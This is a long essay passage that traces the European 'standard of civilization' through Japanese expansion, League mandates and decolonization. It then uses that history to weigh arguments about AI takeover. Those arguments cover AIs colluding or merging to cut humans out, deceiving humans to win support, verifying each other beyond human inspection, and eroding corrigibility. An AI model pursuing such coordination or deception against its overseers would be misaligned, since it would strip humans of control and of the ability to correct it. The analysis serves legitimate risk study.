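Suzuki (2005), in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*, extends Keene's thesis to Japan. He argues that Japanese leaders were joining a society that required its members to treat one another as equals and encouraged them to civilize everyone else. In his account, the leaders learned both kinds of conduct and thought a civilized power should show that it was capable of both.

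By 1875 the writer Fukuzawa Yukichi had accepted a ranking much like Lorimer's. He called Europe and the United States civilized, placed Japan with China and Turkey among the half-civilized, and described Africa and Australia as savage. Ten years later, impatient with slow reform in Korea, he wrote that Japan should deal with China and Korea as Western nations did.

Japan had already tried this on Taiwan. In 1871 a storm drove 66 people from the Ryukyu Islands ashore there, and Indigenous Taiwanese killed 54 of them. Ryukyu was a small kingdom that paid tribute to both China and Japan, but the Japanese government claimed the victims as its own subjects. It hired Charles LeGendre, a former American consul in China, who argued that China had no sovereignty over people it had failed to civilize, and that a civilized state could therefore take over the task and the land.

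In June 1873 a Japanese diplomat got Chinese ministers to say that some of the island's peoples were beyond their control. Japanese troops landed the following May. LeGendre had recommended punishing the killers as the "ostensible object" and annexing their territory as the real one. Japan withdrew later that year after China paid an indemnity, and in 1879 it abolished the Ryukyu kingdom.

Japan imposed on Korea the kind of treaty it was trying to escape. In September 1875 a Japanese warship sailed close to the Korean island of Kanghwa, almost certainly to provoke an attack, and the Koreans fired on it. Chinese officials, citing a translated textbook of international law, said the ship should not have been surveying so near the shore. The Japanese envoy, Mori Arinori, replied that Korea was outside international law because it had not signed treaties. But he also insisted that Korea was an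 independent state, so that China would have no right to protect it. The treaty Japan obtained in February 1876 declared Korea its equal and gave Japanese consuls jurisdiction over Japanese residents there.

### Status, security and trade

Suzuki uses these events to argue that Japan wanted status, a motive that other historians of the Taiwan expedition stress less. One view is that the government wanted to distract discontented samurai, who rebelled in February 1874, but Suzuki answers that the planning began before the rebellion. He also notes that much of Japan's conduct was for show. The foreign minister traveled to China in Western-style warships, refused to kowtow to the emperor and lectured his hosts on international law. Popular prints of the expedition showed Japanese soldiers in Western clothes and depicted Taiwanese as cannibals, though there was hardly any evidence of cannibalism.

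Western diplomats were unimpressed. Harry Parkes, the British minister in Tokyo, thought Japan was taking a false step "to gratify national conceit". His remark supports Suzuki's account of the motive, though it also suggests that invading a neighbor was a poor way to win European approval.

Fear of the European powers explains Japan's takeover of Korea at least as well. A German military adviser called the peninsula a dagger pointed at Japan's heart, and Japanese leaders expected Russia to take it if they did not. Some looked for a milder solution. In 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, wanted several powers to guarantee Korea's neutrality, which might have left it in roughly Siam's position.

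In the case of Ryukyu, Japan's concern for its security is hard to separate from the European rules. During a dispute over some other islands, Parkes told Japanese officials that nearness gave Japan no title to territory it did not effectively govern, and that if nearness counted, Ryukyu might belong to China. The kingdom's two overlords had tolerated the arrangement for centuries, but under European law a rival could use it to claim the kingdom. So Japan may have abolished the kingdom for its own safety and still have been following rules it had learned from Europe.

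The same difficulty affects one of Suzuki's best documents. In 1884 Hanabusa Yoshimoto, Japan's minister to Russia, asked whether the most civilized Asians should join Europeans in developing barbarous lands. He was also recommending that Japan occupy Taiwan before France did.

Trade is a weaker explanation of the early moves. Kido Takayoshi, a leading minister, opposed the Taiwan expedition because it would cost too much. Japan acquired the island in 1895 after defeating China, and had to subsidize the island's government for about a decade. Trade explains more about how Japan later ran its colonies. It encouraged sugar growing on Taiwan and shipped large amounts of rice home from Korea.

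Japan had also tried to dominate its neighbors long before it encountered European lawyers like Lorimer. It invaded Korea in the 1590s, and a Japanese lord conquered Ryukyu in 1609. It later learned from Europe how to justify expansion in terms that other powers recognized, which mattered once it wanted their consent.

### Recognition for Japan, annexation for Korea

China tried to protect Korea by giving it more treaty partners. Li Hongzhang, the Chinese official in charge of the policy, described it as using one poison to neutralize another. With his help, Korea signed a treaty with the United States in 1882, and with Britain and Germany soon afterwards. He hoped these countries would object if Japan attacked.

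In August 1905, as Japan was winning a war against Russia, Britain renewed its alliance with Japan and recognized Japan's "paramount" interests in Korea. In return, Britain got Japanese support for its position in India. The United States raised no objection. That November, Japan took over Korea's foreign relations. In 1907 the Korean emperor sent three envoys to a peace conference at The Hague, where the delegates refused to seat them because Japan now spoke for Korea. Japan forced the emperor to abdicate and annexed the country in 1910.

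Korea appealed to the rule of sovereign equality at a meeting of the states that upheld it. Those states turned Korea away, and Japan's new standing among them made that easier. This fits the claim that restraint among recognized powers did not protect outsiders, and it shows that a recognized power no longer had to be European.

At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan proposed a racial equality clause for the Covenant of the new League of Nations. A majority of the drafting commission supported it, but President Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it needed unanimity. Britain opposed it, largely because Australia did. Basu Mellish observes that Japan objected only to its own place in the racial hierarchy. In the same weeks, Japanese police and soldiers were killing Koreans who had demonstrated for independence.

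### The League's mandates

Japan also gained a share of Germany's Pacific islands at Paris. It held them under a mandate, governing them on behalf of the League. The victors used mandates for most of the land outside Europe that they took from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. In Article 22 of the Covenant they described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and their development as "a sacred trust of civilisation". Advanced nations would be their tutors. Lorimer had thought much the same, but he had not provided for anyone to supervise the tutors.

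There were three classes of mandate:

| Class | Territories and governing states | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan (Britain); Syria and Lebanon (France) | Provisional recognition as independent nations, with foreign advice until they could "stand alone" |
| B | Tanganyika and parts of Togoland and Cameroon (Britain); the rest of Togoland and Cameroon (France); Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium) | Foreign government, with freedom of conscience, a ban on the slave trade and equal trade for League members |
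| C | South West Africa (South Africa); New Guinea (Australia); Western Samoa (New Zealand); Nauru (the British Empire); Pacific islands north of the equator (Japan) | Government under the ruling state's own laws, as part of its territory |

Jan Smuts, the South African general who helped design the mandate system, at first wanted mandates for former Russian, Austrian and Ottoman lands, some of them in Europe. He thought Germany's African and Pacific colonies were too barbarous even for mandates. The final settlement gave eastern Europeans independent states and placed the African colonies under mandates.

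The Covenant made the inhabitants' wishes a principal consideration in choosing who would govern the class A territories. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule. The following year Britain and France decided between themselves who would govern, and French troops took Damascus.

A Permanent Mandates Commission of about ten experts, most of them from states without mandates, met in Geneva to supervise the system. It read the annual report of each government that held a mandate and questioned an official about it. It published its proceedings and could consider petitions, but inhabitants had to send these through the government they were complaining about, and the Commission would not consider a challenge to the mandate itself. It could not inspect a territory or punish anyone. In 1926 it suggested hearing petitioners in person, but the governments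 that held mandates blocked the idea.

The Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa, resisted a heavy tax on their dogs, and in 1922 South Africa sent troops and aircraft against them, killing about a hundred. The Commission criticized this, but South Africa suffered no penalty. The League at least required a government to defend its conduct to foreigners, which no Indian prince had ever been able to make Britain do. The historian Susan Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), argues that this publicity was the system's main effect, and that people in the mandates were not generally better governed than people in colonies.

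### Iraq's independence

Iraq was the only mandate to join the League. Its people revolted against the British in 1920, and suppressing the revolt cost Britain so much that it looked for a cheaper kind of control. It installed an Arab king, Faisal, and governed through treaties with him. In 1929 Britain announced it would support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932.

In 1931 the Mandates Commission, which had never had to decide when tutelage should end, drew up a list of conditions for ending it. A country had to have a settled government, keep order throughout its territory, defend its independence, cover its own expenses and give everyone regular justice. These conditions put the standard of civilization into an official document, but an international body would apply them.

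Members of the Commission doubted that Iraq met the conditions and worried about its minorities. Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, told them that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy. Iraq gave written guarantees about minorities and joined the League in October 1932. In August 1933 its army massacred Assyrian Christians at Simele.

Iraq's independence was also incomplete. Under a treaty of 1930, Britain kept two air bases and the right to move troops across the country, and the two governments had to consult each other on foreign policy. The arrangement resembled Britain's relationship with the Nizam of Hyderabad, although Iraq had a seat in the League of Nations and Hyderabad did not. Both the timing and the terms suited Britain, whose wishes seem to have mattered more than the test set by the Commission that was supposed to supervise it.

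Passing such a test did not make a state safe, either. Ethiopia joined the League in 1923 after promising to suppress slavery. When Italy invaded in 1935, it told the League that Ethiopia had broken that promise and was too barbarous to be a member.

### From a test to a right

Opponents of empire had been working on an alternative to the test. In 1927 delegates from 36 colonial territories attended the founding congress of the League Against Imperialism in Brussels. They included Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, and Mohammed Hatta, later vice president of Indonesia. Basu Mellish thinks such meetings gave future leaders a common demand for independence for everyone instead of promotion for a few. He gives the Second World War equal weight, because it left the European empires too weak to keep refusing. Japan had driven Britain, France and the Netherlands out of much of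 Southeast Asia, and Germany had occupied France and the Netherlands.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 kept some of the old language. Its first article refers to the self-determination of peoples, but in the chapter on colonies governments promised only to develop self-government, according to the territories' "varying stages of advancement". In 1948 India tried to add a right of self-determination to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but failed. British delegates had argued that colonies differed too much in development and readiness for a universal rule.

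The colonial powers lost the same argument twelve years later, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, on December 14, 1960. It declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that governments should never use a people's supposed political, economic, social or educational unreadiness as "a pretext for delaying independence". It also called for immediate steps to transfer power. By this reasoning, the conditions the Mandates Commission had listed for Iraq could no longer justify delaying any people's independence.

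Eighty-nine states voted for the resolution and none voted against. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, Australia, the United States and the Dominican Republic abstained. Basu Mellish takes this as a sign that even the colonial powers could no longer defend colonial rule as legitimate. He is probably right about most of them, but Portugal fought to keep its African colonies until 1974. The resolution was not binding, and seventeen African countries had already become independent that year, so it did more to settle how states could argue about colonial rule than to bring about independence.

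Basu Mellish also argues that the resolution moved sovereignty from states to peoples. On this view, a colonized people did not have to earn the right, because it already had it and its rulers were violating it. The Charter had already referred to peoples, so the break was smaller than he suggests, but dropping the test was still a real change.

The drafters left open what a people was. They condemned "alien" subjugation, a term borrowed from the 1955 conference of Asian and African states at Bandung in Indonesia. The term plainly covered European rule in Africa, but it allowed the Soviet bloc to vote in favor and didn't oblige new governments to let their own minorities secede. In 1962 the Netherlands and Indonesia agreed to transfer western New Guinea to Indonesia without consulting the Papuans. When Indonesia held the promised vote in 1969, it selected about a thousand Papuans to vote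 and argued that the rest were too undeveloped for an ordinary ballot.

### Civilization turned on Europeans

Keene argues that while non-Europeans were gaining the protection of the first order, the civilizing purpose of the second was entering Europe. He treats the First World War as a turning point, because Europeans now fought one another in the name of civilization. The British Victory Medal has the words "The Great War for Civilisation" on the back. In 1919 the Allies justified taking Germany's colonies by accusing it of "dereliction in the sphere of colonial civilization". Keene finds it ironic that in the war against Nazism the Allies defended civilization against a version of the racism that had once helped to justify it.

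The peace settlements are better evidence of a change in the rules than wartime slogans, since governments at war will call an enemy anything. After 1919, Poland and several other eastern European states had to sign treaties protecting their minorities, under the League's supervision. The great powers accepted no such duty at home. In 1945 the Allies took over all the powers of government in Germany. When West Germany was founded in 1949, Britain, France and the United States let it run most of its internal affairs but kept control of its foreign relations. They divided sovereignty in the middle of Europe partly to reform how Germans governed themselves. This arrangement ended in 1955, having lasted a much shorter time than divided sovereignty in Hyderabad.

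Before that, colonial methods had reached Europe in a much worse form. Nazi Germany seized land in Poland and the Soviet Union for German settlers and treated the inhabitants as inferior races. The Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire wrote in 1950 that Europeans could not forgive Hitler because he had done to white people what they had done to Arabs, Indians and Africans.

Europeans were calling other Europeans uncivilized earlier than Keene allows, though. English officials called the Irish barbarous in the seventeenth century, and Frederick II compared the Poles to the Iroquois in the eighteenth. After 1914, accusers began to target powerful states as well, and to write the accusation into treaties and institutions.

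### Whether universal rights are a civilizing mission

Keene thinks the civilizing purpose survives in the United Nations, whose members are supposed to respect one another's independence while promoting economic progress and human rights. He points to Article 55 of the Charter, development agencies and pressure on governments to become democratic. Nineteenth-century lawyers could avoid choosing between toleration and civilization by applying them to different peoples. Now both apply to everyone, so they can conflict in any country.

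One objection is that many of the people demanding universal rights had just escaped a civilizing mission. Basu Mellish rejects the idea that human rights are simply Western. India helped draft the Universal Declaration and supported its individual liberties. It also sought a self-determination clause but failed to get one. The Indian delegate Hansa Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in Article 1.

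India had also turned these principles against a government of European settlers. In 1946, while still a colony on the verge of independence, it complained to the General Assembly that South Africa was discriminating against people of Indian descent, and asked it to interfere in the name of rights. Smuts, the architect of the mandates, had worked to get a statement of ideals into the Charter's preamble. He now asked for toleration, arguing that this was South Africa's internal affair, but he lost the vote.

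This answers anyone who thinks that human rights are only colonial rule under another name. It answers Keene less completely, because his claim is about the purpose of the rules, which can stay the same even when different people pursue it. Nehru, for example, wanted to modernize India as much as any British reformer had. Still, human rights rules apply to the states that wrote them, and a government that violates them does not lose its country's independence, whereas a civilizing mission in the old sense could end in annexation, as it did in Awadh.

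The rules are not applied equally. Five states, two of them large colonial powers in 1945, gave themselves vetoes in the Security Council. Göl (2026), in *Roundtable Review of Hendrik Spruyt, The World Imagined*, sees a shifting and arbitrary standard of civilization in the European Union's long exclusion of Turkey. But the Union also sets conditions for European applicants, and Turkey can stay out and keep its courts and its tariff, a choice Japan did not have in 1858.

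New states soon had reasons of their own to prefer toleration. Basu Mellish shows that as more of them became dictatorships, monarchies and one-party states, they could agree on independence more easily than on how a government should treat its citizens. At Bandung they called self-determination a prerequisite for all other rights. In 1965 they helped pass a General Assembly resolution against intervention for any reason.

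India had faced the conflict between these principles as early as 1948. British paramountcy had ended the year before, and the Nizam of Hyderabad claimed independence. He complained to the Security Council that India was threatening him. India replied that Hyderabad was not a state and could not bring a complaint, then invaded in September and called the invasion a police action. Most of the Nizam's subjects were Hindus who had little say in his government, and many wanted to join India, so both sides could appeal to self-determination.

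## Could AI systems restrain one another and still rule humans?

By 1960 the protections that European governments had once reserved for each other formally covered every people. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a shared body of law could also protect humans from much more powerful AI systems. He argued this in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, after a workshop where most participants had agreed that future robots must have the right values. By robots he means AIs of every kind. Like most writers on the subject, he speaks of what AIs want, which need only mean the outcomes they reliably work toward.

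Hanson compares the problem to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would want a place where people paid for his skills, sold him what he needed and did not rob or kill him. He wouldn't look for a nation of weak or stupid people, or choose one from surveys of its inhabitants' values. So Hanson thinks that as long as AIs are roughly as capable as humans, humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding, and that what AIs want doesn't much matter if they mostly get it through trade.

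Once AIs are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell. Hanson compares humans in that position to retirees choosing a country to live in, who mainly need the locals to respect their property. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, he expects humans to live well on what they already own. The economy would be so rich that their income should buy a "comfortable if not central place".

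In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that AIs would have reason to apply their law to humans. He says people already differ greatly in power, yet they obey the law because they fear what would follow if they broke it. If AIs gain power gradually and obey the law at each step, he sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate retirees. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties let people live peacefully even with strangers unlike themselves, as long as everyone is similar enough to use these methods.

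The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks, because working people expect to grow old, many have elderly parents, and retirees vote. AIs won't turn into humans, so only the fear of a general breakdown of law would restrain them.

Hanson expects humans to keep their property, but he does not say they would go on governing. Colonial governments often upheld people's title to land while deciding how much power local rulers could keep. Even if Hanson is entirely right, AIs could rule humans, though that would be a much better outcome than most of his critics expect.

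### The colonial reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, quoted Hanson's retirement passage in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and became known for his AI forecasts, commented with a series of historical analogies. He wrote that a tiger would be baffled when a whole band of hunter-gatherers attacked it for killing one child. Hunter-gatherers who raided a village would be just as surprised when thousands of farmers paid for a professional army to punish them.

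For his last analogy, Kokotajlo wrote that Europeans fought each other constantly yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagined a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who expected to benefit from the laws, treaties and balance of power that kept peace among European nations. This prophet "would have been disastrously wrong". Kokotajlo expects AIs to find a similar way to cut humans out, even if the AIs have different designs and owners and have been told to compete.

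Kokotajlo's argument assumes less than Keene's thesis, which describes an order with settled rules. Kokotajlo assumes only that rivals can strike a bargain at someone else's expense, even if they are fighting each other at the time.

But his history is too simple. Europeans often went to war over colonies, and his imaginary prophet would have been right for decades among the Haudenosaunee and for longer in Siam. Kokotajlo also cites the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion, in which foreign powers took territory, money and legal privileges from China but left it with its own government. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he warned that he was not a historian and that a few conquests could not prove anything about AI.

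He developed the argument in a 2022 discussion of Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. In his scenario, several AIs and humanity form shifting alliances, and all but one of the AIs join humans to defeat the remaining AI. The winners must then decide whom to turn on next. The AIs would keep gaining power relative to humans, so humans would eventually be more of a burden to their allies than a help. Long before that, an AI might find it easier to win human support with lies than with promises it meant to keep.

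Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject Hanson's hope in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be a society of AIs. One AI might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might replace themselves with a joint successor.

If there were many AIs, with property and laws, two of them could agree not to touch each other's things without also agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think other AIs would not see an AI that robbed humans as a thief, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen. They add that humans did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, that of humans from other cultures.

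Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether robbing humans would damage AIs' trust in one another. His argument depends on such damage, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect none. Colonial history shows that Yudkowsky and Soares could be right. Britain's conduct toward Indian princes did not make its treaties with France worthless, because the French did not expect Britain to treat them the same way.

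Unlike hens, humans would start out as recognized owners under a law that AIs also used. Taking that status away might alarm a weaker AI, which could fall behind and be the next to lose its property. It would worry less if it saw a firm line between AIs and humans than if it saw only a line between the strong and the weak.

### How AIs might leave humans out of a bargain

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts and work with incomplete information about each other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble making employees serve the owners. He suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, since two AIs could build a third to act for both of them.

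In the simplest version, each AI has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the AI prefers it. If the two functions are *U*₁ and *U*₂, the new AI maximizes

*w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much bargaining power the first AI had. The two AIs then hand over everything they control. They don't need a court to enforce the agreement, because no separate parties remain who could break it. Dai concluded that AIs able to do this would have no use for law among themselves, so efforts to preserve human law for their benefit would probably be futile.

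He also drew a less-noticed conclusion about corrigible AIs, which humans can correct or shut down. Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, but a corrigible AI could not easily merge with one that isn't, because the human right to shut it down would have to either disappear or extend to the merged system. If merging is a big advantage, companies that keep their AIs corrigible will be at a disadvantage, and competition could push humans to give up this means of control.

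Current AI systems are poor candidates for such a merger because they are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can locate a utility function among them. A merger would make an agreement easy to keep, but the AIs would still have to agree on *w*, and each would like a larger share. Rival states have fought over this kind of question even when both wanted peace.

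*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) gives a less exotic reason why powerful rivals might exclude the weak. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans, and a misaligned AI has goals that its makers did not intend.) In the essay's example, two hostile industrial nations want a tribe's land. The tribe offers to help one nation by leading the other's forces into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet many times on other business before the tribe next meets its chosen ally. Hints of the plot leak out, the intended victim makes a better counteroffer, and the tribe loses.

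For this to happen, the two nations only need to negotiate with each other more often than with the tribe, even if they don't like each other, because each round lets whoever is present improve their bargain. AIs that exchange thousands of messages while a human reads one would have the same advantage. A commenter objected that AIs would not all be equally hostile to humans. Those that partly shared human aims might form an alliance around those aims, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. The essay's scenario largely rules this out by assuming that none of the AIs care about humans.

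Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on inspection. Two AIs might be able to examine each other's workings to check that a promise is sincere. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that they both trusted. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Critics of this idea point out that AIs with different owners may not be transparent to each other. Companies keep their models' weights secret from competitors, so one company's AI could inspect another's only if the other's owner cooperated or somebody stole the weights. Even then, it would need proof that the copy it had inspected was the one running. Owners have much better access to their own systems than rival AIs do, and a tool that let one AI check another's honesty would also help an owner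 check both. A human investigator might also pose as an AI and ask to join the conspiracy.

That is a strong reply as long as humans can use the tools themselves. It gets weaker if reading an advanced AI takes more skill than any human has, because the owner would then need another AI to do the reading and some reason to trust it. The reply also doesn't cover copies of a single model, which already share the same weights. But copies working toward the same end are more like one power than a group of rivals.

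Some writers think AIs could cooperate without communicating. They argue that good reasoners facing the same problem tend to reach the same conclusion, so each AI could predict that the others would join a plot and join it too. This is hard to believe when there are several good plans. Two excellent chess players often choose different moves in the same position, and two AIs that both wanted to divide the world could still guess different borders.

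None of these methods would threaten humans if humans could defend themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans facing AI to mice in a city whose laws give the mice most of the property and all of the major decisions. They claim that this arrangement would not last, but don't claim to know when or how the city's human residents would take over. The example is persuasive partly because mice can't hire guards, sue, or understand that somebody is cheating them. It shows what happens when the gap in ability is enormous, but not whether the gap between AIs and humans will become that wide, or how soon.

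### When peace with humans would pay

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AIs that are powerful but not overwhelmingly so. He applies a model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, war is destructive, so there should usually be some peaceful division of what the two sides are disputing that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose humans and a group of AIs dispute resources worth 100. Both sides think the AIs have a 60 percent chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the AIs and 40 − 10 = 30 to the humans. Any division that gives the AIs between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

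Goldstein identifies three ways this can fail, and he thinks all of them are especially likely between AIs and humans:

- The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AIs put their chances at 90 percent, they will demand at least 80. The humans still want at least 30, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought such a war before.
- Power may be shifting. If everyone knows that the AIs' chances will rise from 60 to 90 percent next year, the humans can expect the AIs to reopen any bargain and leave them at most 20. Fighting now is worth 30, so the humans have a reason to attack first.
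- The two sides may lack focal points, the obvious stopping places that enemies use to limit a war without discussing it, such as a river or a rule against bombing cities. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which leaves little for both sides to spare.

Goldstein thinks peace would be beneficial but may well fail. He suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping their growth, making AIs more similar to humans, and letting them take part in democratic politics or even have their own territory.

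His point about focal points applies to relations among AIs, since two AIs would have more in common with each other than either has with humans. Both might, for example, find it more natural to leave each other's data centers alone than to leave humans' farmland alone. They could end up with working limits on conflict with each other but none on conflict with humans, even if neither planned to exclude humans.

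Goldstein leaves out AIs dramatically stronger than humans. He notes that someone who steps on an anthill isn't in a strategic conflict with the ants, because the person has practically nothing to lose in the fight. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write about such AIs, so the two arguments describe different stages and conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The bargaining model can't show how long the stage it covers would last.

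The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose a way to make peace more beneficial. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI without rights has little to lose, because its owner can take whatever it produces and rewrite or delete it at will.

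Their remedy is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. They think a ban on cruelty to AIs would not be enough, because it would give an AI nothing to trade. If AIs had these economic rights, they and humans could make a long series of small exchanges. A side that cheated would lose all the later exchanges, so keeping the peace would usually be worth more than cheating.

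Trade protects someone only as long as the other party needs him to produce what it is buying. The Dutch bought nutmeg from the Banda Islanders only until they could grow it with slaves. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, creatures with enough power will apparently take a human's property if it is worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the human might produce with it. Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on human work remaining valuable. It also lets AIs accumulate property, so humans might end up owning a small part of the economy without anyone breaking the law.

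### An invented example with two AI powers

An invented example shows how these arguments fit together. Two equally strong AI powers each want resources that humans own, worth 12 in total. If they fight over the resources, each has an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 6 on average, and each loses 4 in the fighting. If they agree to split the resources evenly, each gets 6 and loses only 1 in overcoming the humans.

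| What the AI powers do | Gain for each |
|---|---|
| Leave the humans alone | 0 |
| Fight each other for the resources | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Divide the resources between them | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Divide them when humans can impose a cost of 7 on each | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| Trade with the humans | 5.5 |

If humans are weak and there is no trade, the AIs divide the resources. If humans can raise the AIs' losses from taking the resources to 7, the AIs do better to leave them alone, so humans wouldn't have to win a war to protect themselves. Trade worth 5.5 to each AI also protects humans, even if they can't resist at all.

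Suppose trade is worth only 3. If the AIs can't trust each other enough to divide anything, they can either fight for 2 or trade for 3, so they trade. Once they learn to make agreements, they can get 5 by dividing, and the humans lose their protection. In this case the restraint between the AIs causes the harm, as the strong version of the dual-order thesis claims, though that version was hard to establish from European history. If trade were worth 5.5, the AIs would keep trading and the ability to make agreements would make no difference.

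Resistance and trade can also make up for each other. When trade is worth 3, humans are safe if each AI would lose more than 3 in overcoming their resistance and taking their property. Hanson's argument adds that an AI would lose trust among other AIs by robbing humans. If that loss were greater than 5 for each AI, humans would be safe even with no weapons and nothing to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that loss at about zero.

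The example leaves out nearly everything that changes over time. Humans might be able to inflict a loss of 7 today because they can switch off data centers, but only 1 after AIs have taken over the power grid. The value of trade could fall as AIs learn to do what humans do. An AI that expected both changes would have good reason to trade peacefully now and take everything later.

It also treats humans as a single party and leaves out what they keep. If two AIs were the only buyers and agreed on prices, they could take most of the gains from trade and leave humans barely better off than if the AIs had robbed them. It assumes that the two AIs are equally strong, know all the costs, and choose the same course, so neither can defend the humans against the other or betray its partner after the division. It also assumes that neither cares what happens to humans, though many safety researchers are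 trying to build AIs that do.

### How far the colonial comparison holds

One difference is that humans build AIs, whereas nobody in the Americas or Asia built the Europeans. In the 2022 discussion with Kokotajlo, a commenter, apparently Hanson, objected to a similar comparison with horses because horses did not make humans, and humans did not begin in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. If AIs begin as the servants of different people and companies, the commenter suggested, it isn't clear why they would naturally form a coalition against all those they serve.

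Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs was a huge advantage, but only if humans used it to give AIs the right goals or to limit their abilities. He answered the point about service by imagining an island, Atlantis, with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs no army can climb. Europeans arrive in 1500 and can land only with permission. The Atlanteans hire them as servants, craftsmen and managers, but Atlantean law forbids anyone to learn a European language or understand how European machines work. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy.

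Kokotajlo finds it absurd to think the Atlanteans would still be in charge. The strange laws are meant to copy a feature of the AI case, in which humans might be able to use what AIs invent but never understand it. Japan escaped its unequal treaties partly by studying Western law and building a modern navy, but the Atlanteans have no such option.

An invented story can't prove anything about AI, but it can counter the claim that newcomers who start out in service will stay there. In a similar real case, the English East India Company had to ask a Mughal emperor's pardon in 1690 but dominated India by 1820. The Mughals, however, had no say in what the Company's directors wanted, while AI companies choose the data and methods for training their systems. That control is imperfect, and how imperfect it is matters more here than colonial history does.

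Humans also own the hardware. AIs run on chips in data centers that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and for now humans provide all of these. A European expedition, by contrast, brought its own ships and guns. In the terms of the invented example, owning the hardware is humans' best way to impose heavy losses on AIs that turn against them.

The weak point is that a few companies and governments own the data centers, rather than humanity as a whole. A company that shut down its AI would lose money and might lose its market to a rival that kept going. Its managers and its rivals' managers could all have good reasons to wait for better evidence of danger. Ownership is also a legal right, which helps only if whoever controls the building and its security systems will enforce it.

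Europeans excluded others under rules that Europeans had made, such as the discovery rule in North America. AIs would begin under laws that humans wrote, which already recognize humans as owners and citizens and mostly treat AIs as property. That gives humans a better start than any colonized people had. But the Cherokees won their case in the Supreme Court and lost their land anyway, because the president did not act on the judgment. If AIs came to draft most contracts, advise the judges and run the police systems, it would matter less that humans wrote the statutes.

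In other ways humans might be worse off than colonized peoples were. Colonial governments needed local workers, taxpayers and rulers, which gave them a reason to keep people alive and sometimes to bargain with them. Advanced AIs with robots might not need humans for any of these roles. Photographs and testimony from the Congo also moved thousands of people in Britain who had nothing to gain, and AIs might not respond to suffering in that way.

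The comparison is closest if the rival powers are governments or companies that use AI, rather than AIs acting for themselves. Two such powers could agree to leave each other's systems alone while each uses its own to dominate everyone else. Explaining this would require no new theory about what AIs want or whether they can read each other's weights. But humans would be ruling other humans with better tools, and the safeguards against that would be mostly political.

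### Giving up decisions one at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another way humans could lose power, even if AIs do not plot together and no AI wants to rule. They observe that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments have to give some weight to what people want because they need taxpayers and soldiers.

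If AIs can do the work more cheaply, this need gradually disappears. A company that leaves its decisions to AI outcompetes one that waits for human approval. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore citizens they hardly tax. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, but people could end up unable to steer the result.

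Rule by AI could resemble divided sovereignty in some respects. The Nizam of Hyderabad gave up control of his foreign relations but kept his throne, and a human board or parliament could likewise keep its formal authority while AIs made most of the decisions. Past practice can also become a justification for continuing it. Henry Maine treated earlier British interference in Kathiawar as evidence of a right to interfere again. If an AI has set a hospital's budget for ten years, a manager who overrules it will probably have to explain why, and may no longer have staff who can prepare a budget without it.

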